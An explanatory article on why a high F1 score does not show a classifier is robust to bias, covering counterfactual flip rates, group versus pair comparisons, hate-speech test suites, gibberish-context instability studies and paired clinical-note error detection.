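# Why a high F1 score does not show that a classifier is robust to bias, and what flip rates and F1 differences add

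## What does an F1 score measure, and what does robustness to bias mean?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. Many classifiers are detectors, which answer a yes-or-no question about each input, such as whether a comment is hate speech, whether a clinical note contains an error, or whether code has a security hole. Developers usually test a detector on a fixed set of items that people have already labelled with the right answers, and they often report the result as one number, the F1 score. Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, lists F1 among the most widely used measures in machine learning and language processing, but argues that flawed assumptions make it unsuitable in most contexts.

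F1 measures how well a detector's answers match the labels in a given collection. It does not measure whether those answers would stay the same if someone changed a detail that should not matter, such as the name of a comment's author. A detector can match the labels well even if its answers depend on such details.

### The four outcomes and the formula

For example, a hate speech detector might be tested on 200 comments, 100 hateful and 100 harmless. "Hateful" is the positive class, the class the detector is meant to find. Each answer falls into one of four cells.

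| | Comment is hateful | Comment is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Detector answers "hateful" | 80 true positives (TP) | 20 false positives (FP) |
| Detector answers "harmless" | 20 false negatives (FN) | 80 true negatives (TN) |

Precision is the share of the detector's "hateful" answers that are right: TP / (TP + FP), here 80/100 = 0.80. Recall is the share of the hateful comments that the detector finds: TP / (TP + FN), also 80/100 = 0.80. The two usually pull against each other. Most detectors produce a score and answer "yes" when it passes a threshold, and, as *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) explains, a lower threshold catches more of the positive class but also sweeps in more negatives. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

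F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

In the example this gives 160 / 200 = 0.80.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it lies closer to the lower of the two. If a detector flags ten of 100 hateful comments and nothing else, its precision is 1.0 and its recall is 0.1. Their ordinary average is 0.55, but F1 is 0.18. F1 is also useful when positives are rare. If one comment in a hundred is hateful, a program that labels every comment harmless is right 99% of the time but has an F1 of zero.

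Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class, each calculated with that class as the positive one. Micro F1 is a single score calculated from the true positives, false positives and false negatives of all classes combined, so larger classes count for more.

### What the number leaves out

The F1 formula does not include true negatives. If the 80 in the table were 8,000, F1 would still be 0.80. It would also be 0.80 if the 80 were zero, meaning that the test set had only 20 harmless comments and the detector wrongly flagged all of them. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), a paper on choosing language models to act as judges, calls this a fatal flaw wherever false alarms and misses both affect the comparison. Macro F1 partly fixes the problem, because the true negatives of one class are the true positives of the other.

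No method of averaging F1 over classes shows which items the detector got wrong. The score is the same whether the 20 missed comments are scattered at random or are all attacks on women, because the number of misses is the same.

F1 also doesn't show why an answer was right. *Enhancing Model Robustness and Fairness with Causality* (Wang, Shu and Culotta, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. It correctly labels "the film directed by Spielberg is incredibly interesting" as positive, but it gives "Spielberg" a weight of 0.874 and "interesting" only 0.576, because positive reviews in the training data often mentioned the director. This shortcut doesn't lower F1 on an ordinary test set, which usually comes from the same pool as the training data and so contains the same coincidence. But it can lead the classifier to label a negative review of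 a Spielberg film as positive.

### Two different things called bias

The word "Spielberg" in that review is a spurious cue, a feature of the input that should not affect the correct label but may affect the model's answer. Statistics alone does not separate such cues from legitimate evidence, since both correlate with the label. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, therefore use causality to define a feature as spurious if intervening on it would not change whether the label applies. Replacing "interesting" with "boring" makes the review less favourable, whereas replacing Spielberg with another director does not.

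Cue bias is a model's tendency to change its answer because of a spurious cue. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) describes an example in a model that scored comments for toxicity, meaning rudeness likely to drive people out of a discussion. The model rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%.

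Response bias is a tendency to prefer one answer regardless of the input. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) tested SiftNinja, a commercial moderation product, on 3,728 short sentences written to probe hate speech detectors. SiftNinja correctly classified 86.6% of the harmless sentences and 9.0% of the hateful ones, so it labeled about nine in ten sentences "not hateful".

The two can occur separately. On sentences that differed only in the group they named, SiftNinja's accuracy was poor but nearly level, between 23.0% and 27.6% for all seven groups. Another detector in the same test, a BERT language model trained on labelled tweets, did far better overall, but it was right on only 34.9% of the sentences about women, compared with 69% to 74% for each other group. The two can also occur together. SiftNinja had a strong tendency to label sentences "not hateful" unless they contained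 a slur. It caught half of the hateful sentences built on slurs, but was right on only 18.5% of the sentences in which members of a group used a reclaimed slur harmlessly about themselves.

Measuring a cue's effect requires removing response bias first. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions in which the cue is an authority's endorsement of a wrong option. The experimenters run every item with and without the cue, because models prefer options early in the list even when there is no cue. If a model picks option A 30% of the time without the cue and 50% of the time when the cue favours A, the cue accounts for only 20 percentage points.

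A detector is robust to a cue if adding, removing or altering that cue doesn't change its answers, provided the right answers stay the same. Robustness is always specific to a cue, so a detector may ignore authors' names but still react to spelling.

### Changing one detail

The direct way to test for cue bias is to build a counterfactual pair, which is two inputs that are identical except for one deliberate edit. A label-preserving edit, such as replacing Spielberg's name with another director's, leaves the correct answer unchanged, so a robust model should give the same answer. A label-changing edit, such as replacing "interesting" with "boring", reverses the correct answer, so a good model should change its answer. Testers need both kinds because a program that always answers "harmless" will pass every label-preserving test. The counterfactual flip rate is the share of label-preserving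 pairs on which the model's answer changes.

Sorting edits into the two kinds takes judgement. Garg and colleagues point out that "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" look like a label-preserving pair, but people use only the first as an insult. They call such pairs asymmetric, and warn that requiring the same answer for both can harm the more vulnerable group. They expected asymmetry to be rarer when the original comment was harmless, so they scored those comments separately and concentrated on them. Names raise the same problem. In *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) swapped the names of well-known people in online comments, assuming that the name should not matter. But they conceded that "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should receive very different scores.

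### Comparing groups and comparing pairs

An older and still common check compares error rates between groups. Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021), in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, surveyed 146 papers on social bias in language processing and distinguished group metrics from counterfactual ones. A group metric might compare F1 scores on sentences with female names and sentences with male names. A counterfactual metric compares versions of the same sentence that differ only in the name.

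Garg and colleagues show that a model can have equal error rates for two groups without giving the same answer when one group's name is swapped for the other's, and that the reverse is also possible. Suppose that in some test set the comments mentioning Muslims are all about the news and the comments mentioning Christians are all about church events. A detector that classifies every comment correctly has equal error rates for the two groups, but it may still misclassify a comment about a church event that mentions Muslims, because the test set contains no such comments. Another detector can give the same answer to both comments in every pair that differs only in the group mentioned, yet be right only about news comments, so that its error rates for the two groups differ widely.

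This matters in practice because groups seldom appear in matching sentences. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four current language models on the HateCheck sentences. One, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. When Wang and Song kept only the templates that exist in identical form for all seven groups, the model's excess error for Black people shrank to 3.6 percentage points. Most of the false alarms (8 of 13) involved reclaimed slurs, which the suite contains for only some groups. So a good part of the raw gap arose because the test uses different sentences for different groups.

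### From one score to many tests

Behavioural tests of this kind spread through language research between about 2018 and 2021, and one early motivation was a faulty toxicity detector. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017), from Google's Jigsaw unit, examined a model trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The model gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". It had generalised from its training data, where the word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but 0.5% of comments overall. The Jigsaw team wrote sentence templates, filled them with many identity terms to make 77,000 examples, and compared the model's error rates for each term.

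They also retrained the model with extra harmless text containing the affected words. Its AUC on the templates rose from 0.952 to 0.960. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. On the ordinary test set, AUC went from 0.960 to 0.959, so someone looking only at that score would have seen no reason to prefer the retrained model.

Dixon and colleagues compared groups of sentences. Garg and colleagues instead compared each comment with copies that mention a different identity, and averaged the differences in score. Prabhakaran and colleagues then took 1,000 real comments from each of four online sources and replaced a pronoun in each comment with the name of a controversial public figure. Depending on the toxicity threshold, the swap could flip roughly 10% to 40% of the toxic labels.

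Kaushik and colleagues studied edits that change the label. They paid crowd workers to rewrite film reviews so that the opposite verdict applied, with no unnecessary changes. A small neural network trained on the original reviews was 79.3% accurate on originals but 55.7% accurate on the rewritten ones. The same kind of network trained on the rewritten reviews scored 89.1% on rewritten reviews and 62.5% on originals, so the rewritten reviews were not simply harder. Each network had learned patterns specific to the reviews it was trained on. BERT, a larger pretrained model, lost less accuracy on this task.

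Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, asked experts to do similar editing for ten existing datasets. A contrast set is a small group of edited versions of one test item, most of them with a different right answer. On DROP, a reading comprehension test scored by F1, a leading model fell from 79.9 to 54.2, and it answered every question correctly in only 39% of the contrast sets. In the datasets where the researchers checked, people scored only 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the edited items than on the originals. Gardner and colleagues note that failing a contrast set shows that a model's decision boundary is wrong near the original item, but passing one does not show that the boundary is right, because nobody can write out every input near a given item.

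*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) turned these ideas into a general procedure called CheckList, adapted from ordinary software testing. Its "invariance" tests make edits that should not change the label, and its "directional" tests make edits that should move the answer in a known direction, or at least not in the wrong one. Neither needs labelled data, since the tester only compares the model's answers before and after the edit. A third type uses very simple sentences with known answers. In one invariance test, changing the place name in tweets about airlines, for instance from Cuba to Canada, changed the answer of Google's commercial sentiment service on 20.8% of them. A BERT model was right on 91.5% of the benchmark sentences that contained a negation, but failed 84.8% of the simple tests built like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't."

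HateCheck applied the approach to a single task, detecting hate speech. Röttger and colleagues interviewed 21 staff of organisations that deal with online hate, then wrote 29 tests, 18 for kinds of hateful expression and 11 for harmless sentences that resemble them. Two of the detectors they examined were BERT models trained on different collections of tweets. Their macro F1 scores, each on its own held-out data, were 70.8 and 70.3. On HateCheck, the higher-scoring model correctly labelled 20.6% of neutral sentences that named a protected group as not hateful, while the other model correctly labelled 58.7%. The lower-scoring model did worse on sentences about disabled people, getting 37.1% right against 71.0% for the other model.

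*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the tests to ten other languages. In September 2026, Wang and Song tested four language models on the English suite. The models' balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of hateful sentences and the share of harmless sentences a model classifies correctly, ranged from 0.953 to 0.966. Yet when only the group named in a sentence changed, the models gave conflicting verdicts on 0.9% to 10.5% of the hateful templates, depending on the model. Two of the four also missed hateful statements about women markedly more often than the same statements about other groups.

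## How can a model's answers change while its F1 stays the same?

F1 depends only on the total numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. A cue can change some of a detector's answers without changing F1 if the changes cancel out in those totals.

### Comments that trade places

The detector described earlier caught 80 of 100 hateful comments and wrongly flagged 20 of 100 harmless ones. Suppose testers add an author's name to every comment, and the detector now catches ten hateful comments that it missed before, misses ten that it caught before, and gives the same answers on the harmless ones. The name has changed 20 answers, but the detector still has 80 true positives, 20 false negatives and 20 false positives, so its precision, recall, accuracy and F1 are the same.

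At the extreme, the detector could catch all 20 comments it had missed and miss 20 it had caught, while also clearing all 20 false alarms and flagging 20 harmless comments it had left alone. That would change 80 of 200 answers, or 40%, and leave every cell of the table the same. In general, at most 2 × min(TP, FN) + 2 × min(FP, TN) answers can change this way, and this limit shrinks as errors become rarer. A detector that gets 95 of each hundred right has an F1 of 0.95, and at most 20 of its 200 answers can change this way. An F1 that stays very high on the edited comments therefore limits the number of hidden changes. At an F1 of 0.70, with errors split evenly, the limit is 120 of 200 answers, which is too high to be of much use.

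### When a cue tilts the detector towards one answer

Some cues make a detector more or less willing to flag comments in general. The totals then change, and F1 can still stay put. The denominator of F1, 2TP + FP + FN, is the number of actual positives (TP + FN) plus the number of predicted positives (TP + FP), a rearrangement that Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, use in their proofs:

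F1 = 2TP / (positives + predicted positives)

A label-preserving edit cannot alter the number of positives, which belongs to the test set. Call that number P, and suppose a cue changes the true positives by ΔTP and the false positives by ΔFP. The predicted positives then change by ΔTP + ΔFP. F1 keeps its old value F only if

2(TP + ΔTP) = F × (P + TP + FP + ΔTP + ΔFP)

Before the cue, 2TP = F × (P + TP + FP). Subtracting this from the line above leaves 2ΔTP = F × (ΔTP + ΔFP), and therefore

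ΔFP / ΔTP = (2 − F) / F

At an F1 of 0.80, the ratio is 1.2 / 0.8 = 1.5, so F1 stays the same only if the detector drops three false positives for every two true positives it loses. This is exact for changes of any size.

Now suppose that adding a friendly greeting to the start of each comment makes the detector flag fewer comments. It stops flagging 12 of the 80 hateful comments it used to catch and 18 of the 20 harmless ones it used to flag by mistake. The middle column of this table shows the result, and the last column shows the effect of a cue that makes the detector flag more comments.

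| | Original comments | Cue makes it less willing to flag | Cue makes it more willing to flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 80 | 68 | 100 |
| False positives | 20 | 2 | 50 |
| False negatives | 20 | 32 | 0 |
| True negatives | 80 | 98 | 50 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Answers changed | | 30 of 200 | 50 of 200 |

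In each column, the detector makes one error for every two hateful comments it catches (40 to 80, 34 to 68, 50 to 100), counting both missed hateful comments and harmless comments flagged as hateful. F1 depends only on that ratio, so it is 0.80 in every column. A moderation team that compared F1 before and after the greeting was added would see no change, even though the number of hateful comments the detector missed had risen from 20 to 32.

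The middle column shows nearly the largest shift of this kind that is possible, since the cue has removed almost all the false positives. A smaller shift, such as losing four true positives and six false positives, also leaves F1 at 0.80.

The figure of 30 changed answers assumes that the greeting pushes every answer in the same direction, which can't be checked from the two sets of totals alone. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* that if a classifier gets *a* of *n* items in a class right before an edit and *b* right after it, the number it gets right both times lies between max(0, a + b − n) and min(a, b). The detector was right on 80 of the 100 hateful comments before the edit and 68 after it, so it was right both times on between 48 and 68 of them, and between 12 and 52 answers changed. Among the harmless comments, between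 18 and 22 answers changed. The total number of changed answers is therefore between 30 and 74, and finding the exact number requires comparing the answers one by one.

### Why F1 is least sensitive where developers tend to put it

Tuning makes a real cue more likely to produce the ratio of 1.5. Developers often set a detector's threshold at the value that gives the highest F1. Lipton and colleagues prove that if the scores are calibrated (for example, 40% of comments with a score of 0.40 are hateful), this threshold is half the highest F1. For a detector whose highest F1 is 0.80, the threshold is 0.40.

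Of the comments right at this threshold, 40% are hateful and 60% are harmless. A cue that lowers every score a little will therefore push about 1.5 harmless comments below the threshold for each hateful one, and F1 will hardly change. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* describes this effect when it calls F1 flat near its maximum. A cue that lowers scores further also affects comments that the detector was surer about. Most of those are hateful, so the detector loses more correct flags for each false alarm it removes, and F1 starts to fall. F1 is therefore worst at catching mild cues that act on borderline comments.

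F1 hides these changes more when positives are rare. ROC space plots the share of positives a detector catches against the share of negatives it wrongly flags. *Never mind the metrics -- what about the uncertainty?* (2022) shows that points with equal F1 form straight lines in this space, with a slope that depends on how common positives are. If the example had 1,000 harmless comments instead of 100, with the same 20 false alarms, the greeting would cut the share of harmless comments wrongly flagged from 2.0% to 0.2%. Few people would notice that change, yet it would offset a 12-point drop in recall and leave F1 the same.

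### Net change and gross change

Accuracy did move in the example, from 0.80 to 0.83, so it may seem a better guide. It has the same weakness in a simpler form. A changed answer to a yes-or-no question always changes whether the answer is right. It is either a harmful flip, from right to wrong, or a helpful flip, from wrong to right. Qiao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *TIVS*, write the consequence as two equations, which in words are:

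change in accuracy = (helpful flips − harmful flips) / number of items

flip rate = (helpful flips + harmful flips) / number of items

With the greeting, there were 18 helpful flips and 12 harmful ones. Accuracy rose by only 3 points because it reflects the net change of 6 answers, while the flip rate was 15% because it counts all 30 flips.

Changes can also cancel out in F1, but in a different ratio. In accuracy, one removed false positive offsets one lost true positive, whereas at an F1 of 0.80 it takes 1.5 removed false positives. If the greeting had removed 12 true positives and 12 false positives, accuracy would have stayed at 0.80 and F1 would have dropped to 0.77. Reporting both scores leaves fewer changes hidden, but neither score changes when the model starts misclassifying one comment and starts correctly classifying another with the same true label.

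Qiao and colleagues saw this effect when they tested TinyLLaVA, a small model that answers questions about images. They asked it 64 yes-or-no questions with and without shuffling the order of the pieces into which it divides a picture. It got 50 right each time, but four answers changed, two from wrong to right and two from right to wrong. On a larger set of 192 questions, shuffling changed about nine answers but lowered accuracy by 0.17 percentage points, or a third of one question, averaged over three random shuffles.

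When a question has more than two possible answers, a model can also swap one wrong answer for another. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o 50 public reasoning questions with fixed right answers, then asked them again with the options in the same order and only their identifiers changed. GPT-4o got 39 right each time. Its answers are sorted below by the five outcomes that Wei and colleagues distinguish.

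| Before and after the new option labels | Questions |
|---|---|
| Right both times | 34 |
| Right, then wrong | 5 |
| Wrong, then right | 5 |
| Wrong both times, with a different answer | 1 |
| Wrong both times, with the same answer | 5 |

Eleven answers changed, but the F1 score stayed the same. Going by the two scores alone, anywhere from 0 to 11 right answers could have become wrong. Satla and Nagaraj picked this case after seeing the data, to illustrate the point, so it should not be taken as typical. When they sent GPT-4o the original questions again, word for word, four answers changed, so the new labels probably account for only part of the eleven changes.

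Their wider results varied a lot between models. They reordered the options for ten model versions and compared 500 answers with the originals. Reordering changed 113 answers, while an exact repeat changed 26. Of the 113, 33 went from right to wrong and 48 from wrong to right. In a separate group of thirteen versions, run with other settings, reordering changed 2 of 645 answers and an exact repeat changed 1.

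Ordinary slips in wording can also change answers in both directions. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes an IBM tool that makes one small edit to a text at a time, and it previews results from a larger study on multiple-choice questions. One edit, which swaps easily confused words, had a net effect on accuracy close to zero for every model, yet it changed around fifty of each model's answers.

In a detection task, changed answers can also balance out in the number of positive predictions. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (2025) applied up to 16 kinds of harmless rewriting to 2,732 computer functions and asked two detectors whether each function was vulnerable to attack. The verdict changed in 49% of cases: 25% of all cases went from "vulnerable" to "not vulnerable", and 24% went the other way. The number of predicted positives, one of the two terms in F1's denominator,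 would therefore have barely moved. Whether F1 held steady depends on how many of the changed verdicts were for truly vulnerable functions. The figures also pool two detectors that leaned in different directions, so part of the balance comes from adding them together.

### Why the two directions so often balance

If a model is right most of the time, random changes to its answers should turn more right answers wrong than wrong answers right, because there are more right answers to change. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) investigated why this often doesn't happen when a model is compressed, meaning that its numbers are stored less precisely to reduce the computing resources it needs. Across seven benchmarks, accuracy stayed within 2 points of the original model's, while up to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong.

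Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap between the probabilities a model gives its first and second choices. A small disturbance can reverse their order only when the gap is small, and the gap tends to be small when the model is wrong. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, the average gap was 0.76 for right answers and 0.43 for wrong ones. When the researchers compressed that model to 4 bits by one common method, 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones changed. There were fewer wrong answers, but they were more likely to change, and a fair share of those that changed became right.

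The same reasoning applies to a yes-or-no detector, except that a wrong answer that changes always becomes right. For accuracy to stay at 80%, wrong answers must change at four times the rate of right ones. That is plausible for cues that change only borderline answers, since a detector's mistakes tend to lie near its threshold.

Harmful and helpful flips do not cancel out when edits are strong. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tests models that read images on distorted pictures. For one of them, Qwen3-VL-8B, harmful flips rose from 1.8% of questions under mild distortion to 6.3% under severe distortion, while helpful flips stayed between 1.1% and 1.8%. Severe distortion destroys information that the model needs, so most of the changes are for the worse and accuracy falls visibly. An aggregate score detects damage to the evidence better than it detects a model's reaction to an irrelevant change.

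### Meaningless text in front of the question

In the largest direct test of this pattern, *The Illusion of Robustness* (July 2026), Zhang, Koyejo and Yang placed meaningless text before benchmark questions and measured the effect on each question separately. They made up 10,000 pseudo-words of three to eight random letters and filtered out strings that occur in English with any frequency. From these they assembled ten contexts, each 10,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model processes) or about 21,000 characters long. They put each context in its own message before the question.

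Zhang and colleagues drew 500 questions each from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, and SimpleQA, which asks for short facts. They took another 190 from GPQA, also a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. They tested eight models with reasoning switched off or set to its lowest level. Because models sample their answers partly at random, each model answered each question 20 times without any context and 20 times with context, twice for each of the ten contexts. Another model graded the answers.

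For question *i*, the change in performance Δᵢ is the share of right answers with the gibberish minus the share without it. The average of Δᵢ over all questions is the ordinary change in accuracy. Zhang and colleagues add two measures. Instability is the average size of the change, whatever its direction:

Instability = (1/N) × Σ |Δᵢ|

Worst-tail degradation is the average loss among the worst-hit K% of the questions. With the changes sorted from most negative upwards as Δ₍₁₎ ≤ Δ₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ Δ₍N₎, and m equal to K% of N, rounded up, it is:

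Worst-tail degradation = −(1/m) × (Δ₍₁₎ + Δ₍₂₎ + … + Δ₍m₎)

They set K at 10. Suppose a model's share of right answers rises by 50 points on one question out of ten, falls by 50 points on another and stays the same on the other eight. The average change is zero, but instability is 10 points and worst-tail degradation is 50 points.

Chance alone makes both measures positive. Two sets of twenty answers to the same question will rarely match exactly, and taking absolute values or picking out the worst tenth makes those random differences look like an effect. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran 1,000 simulated experiments in which they drew the "with context" answers from the answers without context, and subtracted the average result from the measured values. For gpt-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, noise accounted for 10.6 of the 20.6 points of worst-tail degradation measured. These are the corrected results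 on MMLU-Pro, in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy without context | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| gpt-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| gpt-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
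| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4 | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

The gibberish did not change gpt-4.1's average accuracy, but its accuracy on the worst-hit tenth of the questions fell by almost 20 points. The steadiest model was gpt-5.5, whose average changed by no more than 0.9 points on any of the four datasets and whose accuracy on the worst-hit tenth fell by 4.3 to 12.2 points. The largest loss on the worst-hit tenth was 53.2 points, for Mistral-Large-3 on GPQA, where its average accuracy fell by only 3.0. To check that picking out the worst questions had not inflated these losses, Zhang and colleagues used half of the answers to choose the worst tenth and the other half to measure the loss. Measured this way, Mistral-Large-3's loss on GPQA was 61.7 points, with a 95% interval from 40.0 to 74.8.

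The changes did not always cancel out. Gibberish raised gemini-3.1-flash-lite's accuracy on GPQA by 8.5 points and lowered DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy on SimpleQA by 5.9 points, and both changes would have shown up in any aggregate score. Low instability can also be uninformative when a model is nearly always wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, gpt-4.1 had an instability of 1.0, but it initially got only 3.8% of the questions right, so few correct answers could become wrong.

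Adding gibberish before a question can arbitrarily correct a model's answer or make it wrong. When gpt-5.4 was asked which of a list of vowels has no vertical axis of symmetry, it chose Z, which isn't a vowel, but it correctly chose E when gibberish came before the question. It also correctly named Liverpool as the team that finished second in Group C of the 2018–19 Champions League, but changed its answer to Napoli when gibberish was added.

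Zhang and colleagues found that large, opposite changes in individual answers can leave overall accuracy steady. Their cue was irrelevant text rather than a person's name or group, so the study is not evidence of social bias. They measured accuracy, not F1, but in a detector the same kinds of change would leave F1 unchanged if they occurred in the ratio worked out above.

The affected questions could not have been predicted from their content. The tenth of the questions that improved most and the tenth that worsened most accounted for 88.3% of the change, but these were different questions for different models. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between the changes in any two models averaged 0.00. When Zhang and colleagues split a single model's answers into halves, the two halves agreed well (an average correlation of 0.73), so the lack of agreement between models is not just noise. A question's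 ambiguity did not predict the changes either. A model's uncertainty about a question, measured by how often its answers varied without any context, modestly predicted the size of the change but barely predicted its direction. Testers therefore can't assume that one model's weak spots will also appear in another.

Even ten tokens of gibberish caused measurable changes, and longer contexts generally caused more. Letting the model reason first helped. When gpt-4.1 was told to reason step by step, its worst-tail degradation on MMLU-Pro fell from 19.7 points to 6.4. Post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, sometimes made degradation worse. On MMLU, the assistant version of Google's Gemma 4 12B answered 78.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 58.5% for the raw version, but its worst-tail degradation was 40.7 points, compared with 24.5.

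## Can a model that barely tells the classes apart earn a high F1?

A model that barely tells the classes apart can earn a high F1 if the test set contains enough positives and the model leans towards answering "yes". In the earlier example, a greeting made a detector less willing to flag comments, but F1 stayed at 0.80. Some models lean towards one answer all the time, without such a cue. This constant leaning is called response bias, and it can raise F1 without improving how well the model separates the classes.

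Psychologists met the same problem in perception experiments. Two people may hear faint tones equally well, yet one reports far more of them because he answers "yes" whenever he is in doubt. Signal detection theory, which Green and Swets set out in a 1966 book, therefore measures the ability to tell signal from noise separately from the readiness to answer "yes", whereas F1 combines both in one score.

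### The F1 of a model that always answers "yes"

Suppose that a share π of the N items in a test set is positive, and a model answers "yes" to all of them. It finds every positive, so TP = πN and FN = 0. It also wrongly flags every negative, so FP = (1 − π)N. Then

F1 = 2πN / (2πN + (1 − π)N) = 2π / (1 + π)

| Share of positives in the test set | F1 of always answering "yes" |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 |
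| 10% | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 77% | 0.87 |
| 90% | 0.95 |

A model that always answers "no" has an F1 of zero on all of these test sets, although it ignores the input just as a model that always answers "yes" does.

The same calculation works for a model that flags a share p of the items at random. On a large test set, it has πpN true positives and pN predicted positives, so F1 = 2πp / (π + p). With equal numbers of positives and negatives, the model gets an F1 of 0.33 if it flags a quarter of the items, 0.50 if it flags half, 0.60 if it flags three quarters and 0.67 if it flags everything. So a model that has learned nothing about the task can raise its F1 by flagging more items.

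These cases occur in practice. PrimeVul, which tests whether models can spot security holes in code, has 435 vulnerable functions and 435 repaired ones. *AEGIS* (2026) points out that calling every function vulnerable gives an F1 of 0.67 there, even though it is wrong about every repaired function. In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) found a published results table for a similar test in which this constant guess had the highest F1 of all the methods. The 77% in the table above is the share of hateful templates among the HateCheck templates that Wang and Song compared across groups (325 of 421). Calling all 421 hateful would give an F1 of 0.87.

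### Clinical notes that differ by one sentence

In *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, Zhang and Beheshti (2026) measured how far response bias accounts for F1 scores when a model detects whether a clinical note contains an error. Researchers usually build tests for this task by inserting an error into a correct note, so most notes have a counterpart that differs by one sentence. In one pair, the correct note names the bacterium *Haemophilus influenzae* and the erroneous one names *Streptococcus pneumoniae*. These are counterfactual pairs in which the edit changes the label.

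Zhang and Beheshti tested 15 open-weight language models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, five of which had extra training on medical text. A hospital can run open-weight models on its own computers without sending patient data elsewhere. The researchers gave the models one note at a time, without worked examples, and matched up the answers afterwards.

Each model ran with two prompts, a neutral one to act as a skilled doctor reviewing the text and a conservative one to prefer "no error" when the note was ambiguous. With each prompt, it ran once always choosing the most probable next word and once sampling with some randomness. Fifteen models in these four configurations on four test sets make 240 runs, or 60 per test set. The last two columns below give, for each test set, the F1 of always answering "error" and the best F1 among the 60 runs.

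| Test set | Language | Notes with an error | Clean notes | Pairs | F1 of always "error" | Highest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS-Test | English | 311 | 286 | 286 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| MedErrBench-EN | English | 104 | 104 | 104 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| MedErrBench-CN | Chinese | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| MedRECT-JA | Japanese | 190 | 105 | 190 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Only on MedErrBench-EN did any run beat the constant answer by more than 0.02.

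Two of the test sets needed some reconstruction. MS-Test does not record which notes belong together, so the researchers matched them by shared words and left 25 erroneous notes unpaired. In MedRECT-JA, 190 erroneous notes share 105 clean ones, so one misjudged clean note can cause errors in several pairs.

### The both-correct rate

A model's two answers to a pair can combine in four ways.

| | Clean note: "no error" | Clean note: "error" |
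|---|---|---|
| Erroneous note: "error" | Both correct | Both flagged |
| Erroneous note: "no error" | Both cleared | Reversed |

The both-correct rate is the share of pairs in the top left cell. It cannot exceed the lower of two simpler rates: sensitivity, which is another name for recall, and specificity, the share of negatives that a model correctly clears. To get a pair right, the model must both flag the erroneous note and clear the clean one, so

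both-correct rate ≤ min(sensitivity, specificity)

A model that always answers "error" has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. Its both-correct rate is therefore 0, but its F1 is 0.67 when half the notes contain errors.

If a model's answers to the two notes were independent, its both-correct rate would be sensitivity × specificity. For a coin toss this is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, which Zhang and Beheshti use as the chance level for balanced sets. For MedRECT-JA they use 22.9%, the rate for random guesses that label notes erroneous as often as erroneous notes occur in the set. Their independence ratio is a model's actual both-correct rate divided by its sensitivity × specificity. A ratio below 1 means that the model gets both notes right less often than its accuracy on single notes would predict.

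The ratio falls below 1 when a model tends to give both notes the same answer. This is likely when the notes differ in only one sentence, because anything in the shared text that makes the model more likely to answer "error" does so for both notes.

### What the clinical study found

Averaged over the four test sets, 13 of the 15 models had a both-correct rate below 25%. The exceptions were the general model Qwen 3-32B (28.0%) and the medical model UltraMedical 70B (25.7%). Gemma 3-4B had the lowest rate, 4.6%. It flagged 94.2% of the erroneous notes and 92.8% of the clean ones.

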